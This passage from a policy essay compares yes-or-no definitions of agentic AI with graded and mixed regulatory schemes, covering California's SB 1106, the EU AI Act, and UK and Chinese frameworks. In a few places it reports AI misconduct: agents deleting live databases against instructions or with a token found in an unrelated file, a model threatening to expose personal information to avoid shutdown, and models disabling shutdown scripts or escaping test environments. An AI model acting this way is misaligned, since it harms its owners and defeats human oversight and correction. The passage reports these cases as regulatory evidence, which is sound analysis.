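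Osmond and Jego also argue that levels can do practical harm. If regulators define agentic AI as Level 4 or 5 systems, they create a de facto safe harbour for Level 3 systems, which would be exempt from the duties. Level 3 systems use a single model to plan and carry out several steps "without persistence", which presumably means that they stop when the task is done. Configuration B seems to fit that description because it works until it has settled a claim, so the retailer could pay refunds automatically without having any duties under the law.

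Osmond and Jego do not specify whose levels they mean, and none of the eleven definitions they survey uses Level 4 or 5 as a boundary. The closest are in guidance from the European Data Protection Supervisor and a European Commission report, which both use "agentic AI" only for several coordinated agents. A law based on either definition would miss a single agent with access to payments, but the cause would be a yes-or-no boundary in the wrong place. A graded scheme could give Level 3 systems their own duties, so the safe-harbour example is a better argument against a poorly defined label than against levels.

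### California's attempt at a definition

SB 1106 shows how hard it is to define the label well. The June version applied only to "stochastic" AI, meaning AI whose output is partly random, and required three capabilities at once. The California committee called this "neither simple nor broad". The Center for AI and Digital Policy, the only group to register a position, pointed out that enforcement agencies would have to establish "the degree to which a system is stochastic" before any duty applied, which is the kind of measurement problem a yes-or-no label is supposed to avoid.

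The Center also objected that a system could escape the definition by lacking one of the three capabilities, and that details such as purchases and logins would become outdated. Its own replacement definition would require only one of three functions, but would cover only AI "with multiple coordinated AI agents". If the refund assistant is a single agent, none of its configurations would qualify, including C.

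The committee wanted a broad definition because other statutes would borrow it. California's definition of "artificial intelligence" took effect in January 2025, and eighteen months later it appeared in 13 sections of the state's codes. Lawmakers can narrow a broad term for a particular statute more easily than they can widen a narrow one. The committee also expected technical features to become obsolete, and concluded that a definition will last longer if it describes a system's function rather than its inner workings. Osmond and Jego advise nearly the opposite, which is to look at how engineers have built the system. A definition based on structure is easier to check against a particular product.

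The July text, as GovBuddy reproduces it, mostly follows the committee. It drops "stochastic" and no longer requires a system to reach outside its own network, which is now just one example of acting in the world. It excludes any system that only responds to a user's direct prompts and also lacks access to outside networks or the computer's command line. The second condition is useful because a developer could argue that every agent only responds to prompts, since a person has to start it. The drafting was still rough, as the list of ways to act in the world ends with "operating outside its own", without a noun.

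Meeting the definition would have had few consequences. The state's Office of Emergency Services would have had to cover agentic AI in its recommendations on threats to critical infrastructure. The Department of Technology would have had to list the agentic systems that state agencies use, develop or buy. Each entry would have described the decisions the system can make or support, the alternatives to it and the safeguards in place. The existing inventory covers only high-risk automated decision systems, such as those that affect access to housing, jobs or credit. Agentic systems would have been listed whatever their risk, including, for example, an agent that books meeting rooms at a state university.

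Senator Christopher Cabaldon, who wrote the bill, argued that without such distinctions the legislature could over-regulate or under-regulate "tools that vary widely in what they can do". Taken literally, his argument supports having more than two classes. A yes-or-no definition makes more sense as a first step, because later statutes could have subdivided the category.

They will not get the chance from this bill. The privacy committee approved it by 12 votes to 0 on 1 July, with no registered opposition. On 5 August it went to the suspense file, a holding list for bills with estimated state costs of $150,000 or more (Szigeti, *Final Suspense Hearings Clear the Way for End-of-Session Action*, 2026). The Assembly Appropriations Committee kept it there on 13 August. The committee's *Suspense File Hearing, August 13, 2026* (2026) records the decision as "Hold in committee" and gives no reason.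 CSAC, the state's association of counties, describes the bills that did not advance as "effectively dead" in its *Legislative Update* and reports that the fiscal committees held about a quarter of 854 bills.

The bill's failure is therefore weak evidence against the definition. The Senate's earlier vote of 39 to 0 is not evidence for it, because SB 1106 was still a bill about companies that sell personal data when senators voted in May (FastDemocracy, *Data brokers*, 2026). Neither chamber has held a floor vote on the agentic definition.

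### Duties that do not come in degrees

California's inventory requirement suits a yes-or-no trigger because a system is either on the list or not. Listing a system also takes little work, so a definition that covers too much does little harm. An unnecessary entry for the room-booking agent might waste an afternoon. A regulator that wants to grade systems later must first know that they exist, so even supporters of graded duties have a use for a register with a simple entry test.

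A duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI is similar, because the retailer either tells the customer or does not. Disclosure is also popular with legislators. Miller (2026), in *California lawmakers send sweeping slate of AI bills to governor*, reports that requirements to disclose or review AI use were among the aims of more than 20 bills that reached the governor. Disclosure does not depend on the word "agent", though, because a customer has much the same interest in knowing whether a machine wrote the reply when the machine can only answer questions. The E-SIGN Act's rule on electronic agents fits the yes-or-no form better, since it concerns whether a contract is valid, and a court has to decide that one way or the other.

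Testing, record-keeping and insurance are different because the law can require more or less of them. A legislature can attach them to a yes-or-no label, but it then has to choose one amount for every system the label covers. A test that B's owner can afford may be too weak for C. A test strict enough for C makes B's owner pay for precautions B does not need, and gives other firms a reason to design products that stay just outside the definition.

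### The structural test on easy and hard cases

Osmond and Jego's account of the loop could become a legal test. A system would count as an agent if its scaffold runs at least some of the model's tool commands without a person confirming them and feeds the results back to the model for another pass. The table applies this test and California's July text to the three refund assistants and to three harder cases.

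| System | Structural test | California's July text |
|---|---|---|
| A: drafts replies for a clerk | Not agentic | Not agentic |
| B: pays refunds up to $100 | Agentic | Probably agentic |
| C: cuts refund costs over a quarter | Agentic | Agentic |
| B, with the loop capped at two steps | Agentic | Unclear, since two steps may not make a goal "multistep" |
| A, with read-only access to order records | Agentic | Unclear, since a lookup uses a tool but changes nothing |
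| B, with a clerk approving every command | Not agentic | Probably not agentic, since it waits for consent |

Unlike the July text, the structural test gives a clear answer in all six rows, though those answers may not be sensible.

With a cap of two steps, the assistant can look up an order on the first pass and pay the customer on the second. The cap hardly reduces what the assistant can do, so the test is right to include it as an agent. If the retailer lowers the cap to one, the assistant pays on the customer's word alone, and no result goes back to the model. It then fails the second condition and is no longer agentic, although it puts the retailer's money at greater risk. A drafter could remove that condition and ask only whether commands run without confirmation. The definition would then resemble the E-SIGN Act's, and would cover single-pass programs that Osmond and Jego do not regard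 as agents.

Read-only tools cause the opposite problem. Once the retailer lets configuration A look up orders before it drafts, A is agentic under the structural test, even though a clerk still reads and sends every reply. Reading can do harm, since the assistant could put one customer's address into another customer's letter, but it would be odd to give A all the duties of a system that pays out money. If the drafter exempts tools that only read, they must still decide how to treat an assistant that can write to its own notepad, comment on a customer's file, or change the customer's address. That requires deciding how consequential a change must be, which is a question of degree.

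Requiring human approval of every command looks like a simpler test, but only if the approval is real. According to the California committee's analysis, the software engineer Jason Lemkin was trying out a coding agent from the company Replit in 2025 when it deleted a live database with data on more than 1,200 executives, despite explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval. Osmond and Jego describe an agent's behaviour as "strictly bounded" by its instructions and its permissions. The Replit case suggests that instructions do not strictly bound behaviour, but it supports their emphasis on permissions. A legal test should therefore count an approval step only if the scaffold blocks the command until somebody clicks to approve it. Even then, the click can be the rubber stamp that Feng and colleagues worry about, and how much attention is enough is again a matter of degree.

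A yes-or-no definition therefore still raises questions of degree, mainly about the importance of what the tools can change and the quality of the approval. The defenders' best reply is that a legislature can answer each of these questions once, when it sets the boundary. For example, it could decide that read-only tools count and that only enforced approval takes a system outside the definition. Thousands of firms could then rely on those answers, which is the saving that Kaplow describes. A graded scheme has to answer the same questions about lookups and unread approvals at every boundary between tiers. Lawmakers who adopt a yes-or-no label can also still recognise degrees elsewhere, just as a country can require a number plate on every motor vehicle and tax large engines more than small ones.

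This reply is convincing for registers and other cheap, uniform duties, but less so for expensive ones. If read-only tools count, the label covers most commercial chatbots, which now routinely search the web before answering. The label would then do little to help a regulator identify which systems need attention. A legislature that wanted the retailer to test C before launch, but only to register A with its order lookup, would have to write the difference between them into the duties.

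## The case for ignoring agenticness and regulating uses and actions

Some lawyers and regulators would leave the difference between configurations A and C out of the law. They think harm depends on what a company uses a system for and what it allows the system to do, so those facts should trigger the duties. In their view, an "agent" label or an autonomy score adds nothing.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* describes how the Dutch tax authority used an automated scoring system that marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. The debt recovery that followed did them serious long-term damage. Because the system only produced scores, a scheme that scaled duties with agenticness would have given it some of the lightest duties despite the harm.

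The other case is an experiment by the AI company Anthropic, described in *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026). Anthropic's model Claude ran a small office vending machine for a month, choosing the stock and setting the prices. It sold novelty metal cubes below cost and lost money. A later version at the Wall Street Journal's offices lost over $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. This agent was far more agentic than the Dutch system but did far less harm, because it controlled only a vending machine. Gardhouse and colleagues instead conclude from the experiment that an agent's competence can be uneven in ways that are hard to anticipate.

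### Responsibility stays with the company

Much existing law ignores agenticness. New Zealand's Commerce Commission issued guidance in November 2026 on how fair trading and competition law apply to AI. According to News Wire's *Commerce Commission AI guidance for New Zealand businesses* (2026), a firm can be liable if its chatbot promises a refund policy the firm does not offer, even if an outside provider supplied the chatbot. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission refuses to treat AI agents as independent actors.

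Four British regulators have addressed the question jointly through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF): the CMA (competition and consumer protection), the FCA (financial conduct), the ICO (data protection) and Ofcom (communications). Their joint statement of 30 October 2026, announced in the DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), sets out how existing legal frameworks apply to personal AI agents. In a letter of 16 November, the DRCF (2026) told ministers what the regulators expect of firms that sell such agents. The ICO had already warned companies that they remain responsible for personal data even when an AI system acts autonomously, as Hodge (2026) reported in *Companies responsible for decisions made by 'autonomous' AI, says ICO*.

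The reasoning is clearest in data protection. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a "controller" is whoever decides why and how to process personal data. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* argues that a company makes such a decision when it chooses to use an agent, so it cannot separate the agent's actions from its own. The Dutch tax authority tried to do so by arguing that no human had personally decided to discriminate, but the Dutch data protection authority rejected the argument.

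These are outcome duties, which require a company to achieve a result. In theory, the reason for any failure is irrelevant, including how agentic the software was. But *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* finds that regulators soften such duties in practice by publishing guidance. If a firm followed the guidance and still failed, they often require only that it put things right for the future. The paper describes the resulting standard as "due diligence", which is stricter than reasonable care but well short of an absolute duty. A regulator would presumably expect more diligence from a retailer running configuration C than from one running A. If so, agenticness still affects how much the retailer has to do, even though it no longer triggers the duty.

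The paper, which Microsoft funded, also questions whether companies know enough to carry the whole responsibility. A developer knows its model's failure modes but not how customers will use it, and those customers may never hear about the failure modes. Strict duties tied to outcomes can even reward ignorance, because a firm that monitors its agent closely collects evidence that a regulator could use against it, while a firm that hardly monitors can plausibly say it did not know. The paper proposes keeping the company that uses the agent primarily responsible, but making others in the supply chain accountable for risks they helped create.

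### Classification by intended purpose

Duties tied to outcomes mostly take effect after something has gone wrong. A legislature that wants systems tested before launch needs a trigger that exists by then, such as the system's intended purpose, which the EU's AI Act uses.

Under Article 6 of the EU AI Act, a system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of one, that falls under listed EU product legislation, or if its intended use is in one of eight areas listed in Annex III, such as education or the administration of justice. Most of the Act's substantive obligations apply only to high-risk systems. The EU postponed those obligations in June 2026, and they now start on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system.

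The scheme's tiers depend on a system's use rather than its degree of agenticness, so an agent that ranks job candidates is high-risk, while a coding agent that works alone for a week generally isn't.

Gardhouse and colleagues find it uncertain how this gateway applies to agents sold without a particular use in mind. Suppose a developer sells an office agent for "administrative tasks" and a customer has it rank job applicants. Lawyers have not settled whether the classification depends only on the developer's description or whether authorities may also consider how customers actually use the agent. If only the description counts, agents with serious effects on people could fall outside the Act's main obligations.

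The European Commission's draft guidelines of 19 May 2026 would reverse the default by treating a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider explicitly limits its intended purpose and excludes high-risk uses in all the relevant materials, including instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer would not be enough if those materials indicate that high-risk uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable, given what the system can do.

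This would close the most obvious gap, but the developer of a general office agent would have to meet the high-risk requirements or rule out some of what customers might want to buy. Regulators would have to consider the system's capabilities as well as its declared purpose. Those capabilities need not be agentic, since a chatbot without tools can rank CVs that a manager pastes into it. The difficulty comes from generality, which Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade but Chan and colleagues do not include among their four characteristics.

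The 2026 amendments also cover customers who change a system's purpose. If a retailer turns a general-purpose agent into a high-risk recruitment tool, the retailer legally becomes its provider. The original provider must then share technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give the retailer targeted access for testing. The original provider is exempt from these duties if it "clearly specified" that nobody should adapt the system for high-risk use. The same exclusion could therefore keep the original provider out of the high-risk class and excuse it from helping the retailer.

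### An inventory of actions

Nannini and colleagues argue that an agent's legal position depends on the domain in which it works, the external actions it performs and whose rights those actions affect. They say its architecture reveals little about which laws apply, because most agents share the same design. They conclude that a provider's basic task is to make a complete inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected persons.

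The provider then matches the entries to the laws they activate. The next table gives four of the paper's examples in simplified form.

| Agent | What it does | Which EU rules apply |
|---|---|---|
| Customer service | Looks up orders, answers questions, pays refunds | AI Act transparency rules and GDPR; high-risk if it forms part of credit or insurance decisions |
| Recruitment | Ranks candidates, drafts rejections | High-risk under the AI Act; GDPR rules on automated decisions |
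| Coding | Writes, tests and deploys code | AI Act transparency rules; Cyber Resilience Act if the code goes into digital products |
| Accounting | Reads invoices, triggers payments | GDPR; high-risk if it assesses creditworthiness; investment law if it gives investment advice |

The total burden on a company is roughly the sum of the burdens that each action brings, leaving aside duties that overlap. Each action has a yes-or-no trigger, but the total grows as the company adds actions, so the inventory produces something like a graded scheme without anyone having to score the system. The growth is very uneven, since the ability to rank job candidates brings the full high-risk regime and the ability to book meeting rooms brings almost nothing.

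An inventory made at launch can become outdated because an agent's behaviour may change as it adapts to what it encounters. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents whose behaviour changes in untraceable ways cannot currently meet the AI Act's essential requirements. On their view, such changes can prevent an agent from complying with the Act, even though the classification itself ignores them.

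### Triggers in the US federal proposals

The main proposals in the US Congress mostly focus on developers and their models. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. According to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, it would require large frontier developers, which build the most advanced models, to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports. The bill grew out of a longer draft, the Great American AI Act. ArcaMax reports that the draft set the threshold for a large frontier developer at more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

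A revenue threshold imposes no frontier-developer duties on the refund retailer, however agentic its assistant becomes, but it covers a frontier company even if its model only writes text. Its advantage is that an accountant can check it. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organisation that supports the bill, says in a statement published by Capitol Releases that AI is "hard to measure" and moves faster than any law. He proposes a market of independent verifiers.

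Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes two other proposals that were under discussion by early December. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Agenticness is not the stated trigger for either, although a model connected to tools can take many more unintended actions for which its developer could be liable.

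### Whether the inventory is a measure of agenticness

A spreadsheet macro shows what follows from the principle that only uses and actions matter. Suppose a payroll macro with one wrong cell reference underpays 4,000 employees overnight. Its impact is very direct, but it makes no plans and has no latitude in method. An action-based rule would cover the macro because it pays wages. The AI Act probably would not, whatever the macro's use, because its definition of an AI system covers only systems that infer how to generate their outputs, and a macro follows fixed formulas. The Act's use-based duties therefore apply only to systems that first pass a yes-or-no test. A legislature that took the principle literally would have to drop that test and regulate ordinary software too.

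An inventory entry that reads "pays refunds" is the same whether or not a clerk approves each payment. If the provider also had to record which actions need approval, the inventory would measure directness of impact for each action. It would then distinguish configuration A, where a clerk sends every reply, from B, where the assistant pays up to $100 by itself. It would be more informative than a single score because it would also show whom each action affects.

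But B and C would have identical inventories, because an inventory of actions doesn't record the ways they differ, which are latitude, goal-directedness and planning horizon. Both would fall into Nannini and colleagues' customer-service category and carry the same duties before launch. Supporters of the approach can reply that consumer law covers the result. If C wears down customers who have valid claims, the retailer may have treated them unfairly, whatever software it used. That is probably right, but someone would have to notice the pattern before the law could be applied.

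Agenticness can also make the inventory wrong. Brinsa describes an April 2026 incident at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. A coding agent working in a test environment ran into a credential problem, found an access token for the company's cloud provider in an unrelated file, and used the token to delete a storage volume that held the company's live database. An inventory based on the agent's assigned work would have listed only actions in the test environment. A macro with access to the same files would never have searched them for another way to finish its task. What a system can reach therefore depends on how it pursues its goal as well as on the permissions its owner meant to give it.

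To address such risks, Nannini and colleagues would restrict an agent's privileges outside the model, so that the surrounding software blocks an action whatever the model requests. If PocketOS had kept the token out of reach, or limited what the token could do, the agent could not have deleted the database. Strict enforcement would make an inventory much more reliable, and a law based on actions should probably require such enforcement.

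Enforced permissions still do not determine how an agent uses the actions its owner allows. In another Anthropic experiment that Gardhouse and colleagues describe, Claude worked in a simulated company with access to internal emails and a broad goal, such as promoting US industrial competitiveness. It learned from the emails that managers planned to shut it down, and threatened to reveal personal information unless they cancelled the plan. An inventory would have recorded that the agent could read and send emails, but so can an assistant that arranges meetings.

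British consumer regulation suggests how much a law can do without a trigger based on agenticness. When Meta launched its personal agent Muse in the UK in November 2026, the CMA (2026) stated that the same consumer protection rules apply to agents as to any other product. It then explained that, for agents, these rules require suppliers to help customers understand the implications of different levels of autonomy and to let them control the level easily. Unlike the general duty to treat customers fairly, these requirements make sense only for a product whose autonomy can vary.

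An earlier DRCF paper by the four regulators, summarised by the law firm Ashurst, sets out a five-level spectrum of autonomy, from "tool" to a largely theoretical "autonomous actor". MLex's *Challenges linked to agentic AI outpace existing oversight, say UK regulators* (2026) reports that some firms asked for outcome-based rules "tied to different levels of autonomy". Under such rules, a retailer would presumably answer for the same result in configurations B and C, but would have to take more precautions in C.

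## Mixed designs and the rules that already use degrees of autonomy

A legislature can combine a label with a scale if it wants the retailer to register configuration A with its order lookup but test C before launch. It can write a broad, simple entry test that covers both systems, attach light duties to it, and make heavier duties depend on further facts about each system. SB 1106 would have required little beyond an inventory, which is roughly the first half of this design.

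An unnecessary register entry puts little burden on a company, so drafters can define the class broadly and avoid arguing over whether settling a claim is a "multistep" goal. They need finer distinctions only for the more burdensome duties.

A mixed design also avoids the problem of combining different characteristics into one score. Let *d*₀ be the cost of the duties that every system carries after entry. For each further duty *j*, let *d*ⱼ be its cost, *x*ⱼ the characteristic it depends on and *t*ⱼ the threshold. The total burden is then

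*D* = *d*₀ + Σ *d*ⱼ · [*x*ⱼ ≥ *t*ⱼ]

where each bracket equals 1 if the system reaches the threshold and 0 if it does not. Nobody has to decide which of two systems is more agentic overall. A research assistant that plans for a week gets the duties tied to planning, and a program that pays small claims instantly gets the duties tied to direct impact.

### How duties can grow after entry

Under the formula, each duty has its own trigger. Drafters identify the purpose of each precaution and tie it to the characteristic of the system that makes it necessary. For example, a duty to keep logs could apply when a system changes records without approval.

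Stanford Law School's *AI Classification* (2022) describes an early version in which two duties, getting a permit and complying with the scheme's core principles, increase at different points. At the lowest level, a system answers queries from internal data and needs no permit. At the next level, it also uses external data, and the permit is optional. At the level above that, it works with minimal human intervention, the permit is "Optional/Mandatory", and the required compliance with the core principles is "Elevated/High". For each system at that level, someone still has to decide whether the permit is optional or mandatory and whether the required compliance is elevated or high.

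Another method is a rebuttable presumption. Lawmakers choose something easy to measure, and the law presumes that the duty is warranted for any system above a threshold unless the company proves otherwise. The threshold only determines who has to produce the evidence, so it can be fairly crude. The chance to rebut the presumption is less helpful to a small firm, which may find it cheaper to accept an unnecessary duty than to pay for the evidence against it.

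Drafters can also give a regulator or court an open list of factors to weigh, without thresholds or fixed weights. Such a list works well for systems that nobody foresaw. The burden on companies depends on who weighs the factors and when, because a regulator can decide before a duty begins, while a court usually decides after someone has suffered harm.

### Systemic-risk models in the EU

The EU's AI Act combines a presumption with a list of factors to identify general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause harm on a very large scale. Under Article 51, the Act presumes that a model has the necessary "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. The provider can argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. Below the threshold, the European Commission can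 still designate a model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent, using the criteria in Annex XIII:

- the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model;
- the quality or size of the training data;
- the amount of computation used in training;
- the types of input and output;
- benchmarks and evaluations of its capabilities, including how many tasks it can do without further training, how well it learns new ones, "its level of autonomy and scalability" and "the tools it has access to";
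- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users there have access;
- the number of registered end-users.

The Annex sets no minimum level of autonomy and gives the criteria no weights. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, autonomy or tool use "can be decisive". The Commission could therefore designate only the more autonomous of two models trained with the same amount of computation.

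Degrees of autonomy help determine a yes-or-no designation here. Providers of designated models all have the same basic duties, which are to evaluate the model (including by simulated attacks), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The degree of autonomy also affects how providers carry out these duties. The European Commission explains that their risk management has to consider a model's autonomous capabilities and agentic use, and the EU's code of practice sets out how. A provider whose model can work alone for days presumably has more to assess than one whose model only answers questions.

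None of this affects the retailer's move from B to C, because the retailer changes the instructions, not the model. The Act classifies the refund assistant itself by its intended purpose. The reference to tools is also awkward to apply when a developer releases a model without a scaffold, because the Commission has to decide whether to judge it with the tools that customers will probably add.

### Singapore's guidance

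Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, issued in January 2026, is voluntary, so a company that makes its agent more autonomous acquires no legal duty under it. Voluntary guidance can work without an agreed definition of an agent, but a binding test for which companies the law covers would need one, because a retailer that wrongly decided its system was not an agent would face a penalty for failing to register.

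### China's draft standard and safety framework

On 15 July 2026, TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, published a draft standard for classifying and grading the security of AI applications. Autonomy counts in the classification, but it is not a separate factor in the grading. China Briefing's *China’s Draft AI Security Classification and Grading Standard* (2026) describes a procedure in two stages. Developers and operators classify an application by:

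- its scenario, such as finance or healthcare;
- its task, such as generating content, supporting decisions or autonomous control;
- its "intelligence capabilities", meaning how capable and autonomous it is.

They then grade it on the probability and severity of harm. The five grades run from "low" to "extraordinarily major", and the overall grade is the strictest one that applies.

C would therefore get a higher grade than B only if the assessor thought that its autonomy made harm more likely or more serious. Two assessors could agree about how autonomous C is and still disagree about whether its autonomy affects the risk. An agent that books meeting rooms could be highly autonomous and stay in the lowest grade. That seems right, and it brings the draft closer to regulating uses than to Chan and colleagues' idea of agenticness.

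The draft is not yet binding. China Briefing and Digital Policy Alert's *National Standard on Security Classification and Grading Method for Cybersecurity Technology* both give 13 September 2027 as the end of the consultation, which would make it 14 months long. The year may be a mistake, because 13 September 2026 was exactly 60 days after publication.

TC260's broader guidance, the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), followed in September. One of its principles is to grade risks by dimensions "such as" application scenario, level of intelligence and scale of use, and match countermeasures to the grade. Level of intelligence differs from agenticness, since a chatbot that answers difficult legal questions could rate highly for intelligence without being able to act.

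Elsewhere, the framework treats autonomy as a danger in its own right. It cites reports of models that altered or disabled shutdown scripts to continue a task after a user told them to stop. It also cites models that broke out of a test environment and into real systems to improve their scores. TC260 warns that, as autonomy increases, such behaviour could defeat safety constraints and human attempts to intervene. These examples support stricter containment for agents that can run commands, which is a more specific conclusion than the general principle of grading by intelligence.

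Wen Yuheng, a law professor interviewed in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), says the framework is not mandatory but regulators may use it as a benchmark. Ignoring it would not in itself break any rule, but a company that did so might have trouble persuading a regulator that its precautions were adequate.

*《智能助手类智能体安全分级规范与建设指南》发布* (Cao and Xiang, 2026) describes a Chinese industry guide from June 2026 that sorts AI assistants into five levels of protection, with safer products at higher levels. A level 5 assistant can withstand sophisticated, persistent attacks and leaves records that an auditor can trace. Readers could easily mistake the levels for degrees of autonomy because their names include "autonomous" for level 3 and "self-governing" for level 5.

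The law could combine the two kinds of scale by requiring better protection for more agentic systems. The guide also has a fixed rule that, in financial services, a person must review every operation involving money. If that rule covered the refund assistant, neither B nor C could refund the $38 kettle without a clerk's review, however good its protection.

### Fault in the Chinese courts

China's Supreme People's Court gives autonomy a more direct role in liability. Article 3 of its opinion on AI disputes, which the court published in full in *最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》* (2026), tells judges what to weigh when they decide whether someone was at fault, and how seriously:

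- the specific scenario in which the AI was used;
- its degree of autonomy;
- the transparency of the technology and of information about it;
- the potential risks and how far their effects reach;
- what developers, providers and others did to prevent harm, and what was technically possible;
- how far the user could foresee and control the harm.

The list is open because it ends with a reference to other factors. Article 3 also does not specify whether more autonomy means more fault or less. A court could hold that a provider should take more care with a system that acts alone, but the provider could reply that it could not have foreseen what the system would do.

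According to Yablonskaya, the official commentary specifies that developers and providers have a higher duty of care relative to users as autonomy increases. Zhou Jiahai, who heads the court's research office, wrote the commentary with others, and it appeared online the same day as the opinion, according to An Ranran (2026) in *读懂最高法新规*. Judges will probably give the commentary weight, but the rule on autonomy is still less firmly established than the list in Article 3.

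The opinion's legal force is also limited. Zhao explains in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that the court issued it as a judicial policy document, which is neither legislation nor a formal judicial interpretation. It creates no new law, but it guides courts in applying existing statutes and has "significant practical authority". Liability is fault-based by default, so the person harmed generally has to prove fault. Greater autonomy therefore makes a system's provider more likely to pay damages if it skipped a precaution, but doesn't trigger a fixed list of duties.

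AI built into a physical product, such as a self-driving car, comes under product liability instead, where courts look for a defect. The law scholar Sun Haoliang, writing in Legal Daily's *规则转译* (2026), says courts should consider factors including the product's capacity for autonomous learning and the user's degree of control. User control therefore matters under both forms of liability.

Suppose customers in China sued the retailer because C had worn them down. C's high autonomy would shift some of the responsibility to the developer if the court treated the retailer as a user of somebody else's AI, but would count against the retailer if the court treated it as the provider of a refund service. The retailer chose the target and set the permissions, which suggests it should be treated as the provider. Interface's levels raise the same difficulty.

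### The refund assistants under one mixed design

A hypothetical law could combine all the methods described above. A system would meet its entry test if the scaffold runs at least one of the model's commands without a person confirming it. Configuration A would not meet the test in its original form, without tools, but would meet it with its order lookup, as would B and C. Unlike the structural test, this test would also cover an assistant that pays a customer in a single pass.

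Suppose also that the retailer's software lets the assistant make at most 100 payments a day without approval. At up to $100 each, those payments could total $10,000 a day, or $70,000 a week.

| Duty | Trigger | A, with order lookup | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Register the system and name a responsible person | The entry test | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Log every action | The system can change records or move money without approval | No | Yes | Yes |
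| Insure against a week of wrong payments | The cover rises with the payment limits | None | $70,000 | $70,000 |
| Test a full-length run before launch | A presumption, if the system carries lessons from one case to the next | No | No | Yes, unless the retailer rebuts it |
| Review the results every month | The regulator weighs how open the instructions are, whether the system has a target, how many people it affects and how easily the company can undo harm | No | Unlikely | Likely |

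B starts each claim with an empty memory, so the presumption does not apply to it. C keeps notes for weeks, and the retailer has to run it on a simulated quarter of claims before launch. That test might show that the share of valid claims that customers abandon rises from 5% to 15% once C starts asking for a second photograph. The monthly review would look for the same pattern among real customers.

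The retailer could rebut the presumption by proving that C's notes cover only courier delays and that the scaffold prevents C from changing what it asks customers for. C would then be much more like B, and a simulated quarter would add little. B and C need the same insurance because they can lose the same amount of money in a week. A rule based on a single agenticness score would probably have required more cover for C without good reason.

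### Whether weighing factors brings the uncertainty back

A supporter of the yes-or-no label would object to the last row of the table, because a retailer can't know its duties for certain before launch if the answer is only "likely". Open lists of factors create the same uncertainty in court. Two judges could agree on every factor in the Chinese opinion, weigh them differently and reach opposite results.

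The Supreme People's Court's article on how it drafted the opinion, *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (2026), mentions two earlier disputes over AI "hallucinations", meaning false statements that a model presents as fact. In China's first such case, the court found the provider not liable, but in another, where the AI had invented a criminal charge, the provider was liable. Different facts may explain the different results, but providers might still have struggled to predict from these judgments how a court would decide the next case.

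Defenders of mixed designs can reply that the uncertainty affects only part of the law. The retailer can work out the first three rows of the table from its permissions file, and the fourth mainly by checking whether the assistant keeps notes between claims. Only the monthly review depends on weighing factors. A pure standard of care would leave all five precautions to a court's judgement.

The uncertainty can also end before the duty begins. When the European Commission weighs the Annex XIII criteria and designates a model, the provider learns how its model is classified and can prepare to comply. In Kaplow's terms, the law gets its content before the provider has to act on it, even though no one could have determined the classification from the statute alone. By contrast, a company in a Chinese negligence case learns what the factors required of it only after the harm.

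Regulators can make individual decisions of this kind for the few companies that train the most advanced models, but they could not examine every refund assistant. For ordinary businesses, the better remedy is to publish decisions, so that a retailer can compare its system with those in earlier cases. Under Article 22 of the Chinese opinion, courts are to make full use of a national case database, partly to make rulings more uniform. The Supreme People's Court also plans to issue reference cases and answers to judges' questions before it settles on a rule for matters the opinion leaves open, such as copyright in AI-generated content.

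If a regulator published 50 decisions on monthly reviews, the retailer could probably place C with some confidence. That would take time, and the companies in the early cases would bear the legal expense of clarifying the rule for everyone else. AI agents also change quickly, so a decision about an assistant from 2026 may not help much with one from 2028. The reply is therefore persuasive for the EU's systemic-risk models but weaker for small companies that have to decide now. A legislature could protect those companies by penalizing a missing review only after the regulator had told the company it needed one, while still letting customers claim compensation for any harm in the meantime.

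## Whether a yes-or-no threshold causes avoidance

When a yes-or-no label triggers a costly duty, the developer of a system that barely meets the definition may save money by changing the system slightly or describing it differently. Economists use the term "notch" for a threshold at which the total cost of compliance jumps. They call an excess of firms or products just on the cheaper side "bunching", and they have measured it in company sizes, car ratings and taxable incomes.

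### The size of the incentive

Suppose a developer would build a system with agenticness *a*∗ if there were no law. If it builds one with agenticness *a* instead, it loses *k*(*a*∗ − *a*)²/2 in profit. This loss grows with the square of the change in agenticness, at a rate set by *k*. The law adds a fixed cost *C* for any system with agenticness above a threshold *T*.

A developer that prefers a level above *T* has two sensible options. It can keep *a*∗ and pay *C*, or reduce the system to exactly *T* and lose *k*(*a*∗ − *T*)²/2. Going below *T* would lose more profit and save nothing. So the developer drops to *T* whenever

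*a*∗ − *T* < √(2*C*/*k*)

To illustrate with invented numbers, let *k* be $2 million per squared point on some agenticness scale and *C* be $1 million. The square root is then 1, so developers redesign every system that would have been within one point above *T*. Redesigning a system half a point above *T* costs $250,000, much less than the $1 million duty. Redesigning one two points above would cost $4 million, so its developer pays the $1 million instead.

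The width of the band depends on how much the duty costs. If *C* is only $10,000, which might be realistic for an entry in a register, the band shrinks to a tenth of a point. That supports attaching only light duties to a broad label.

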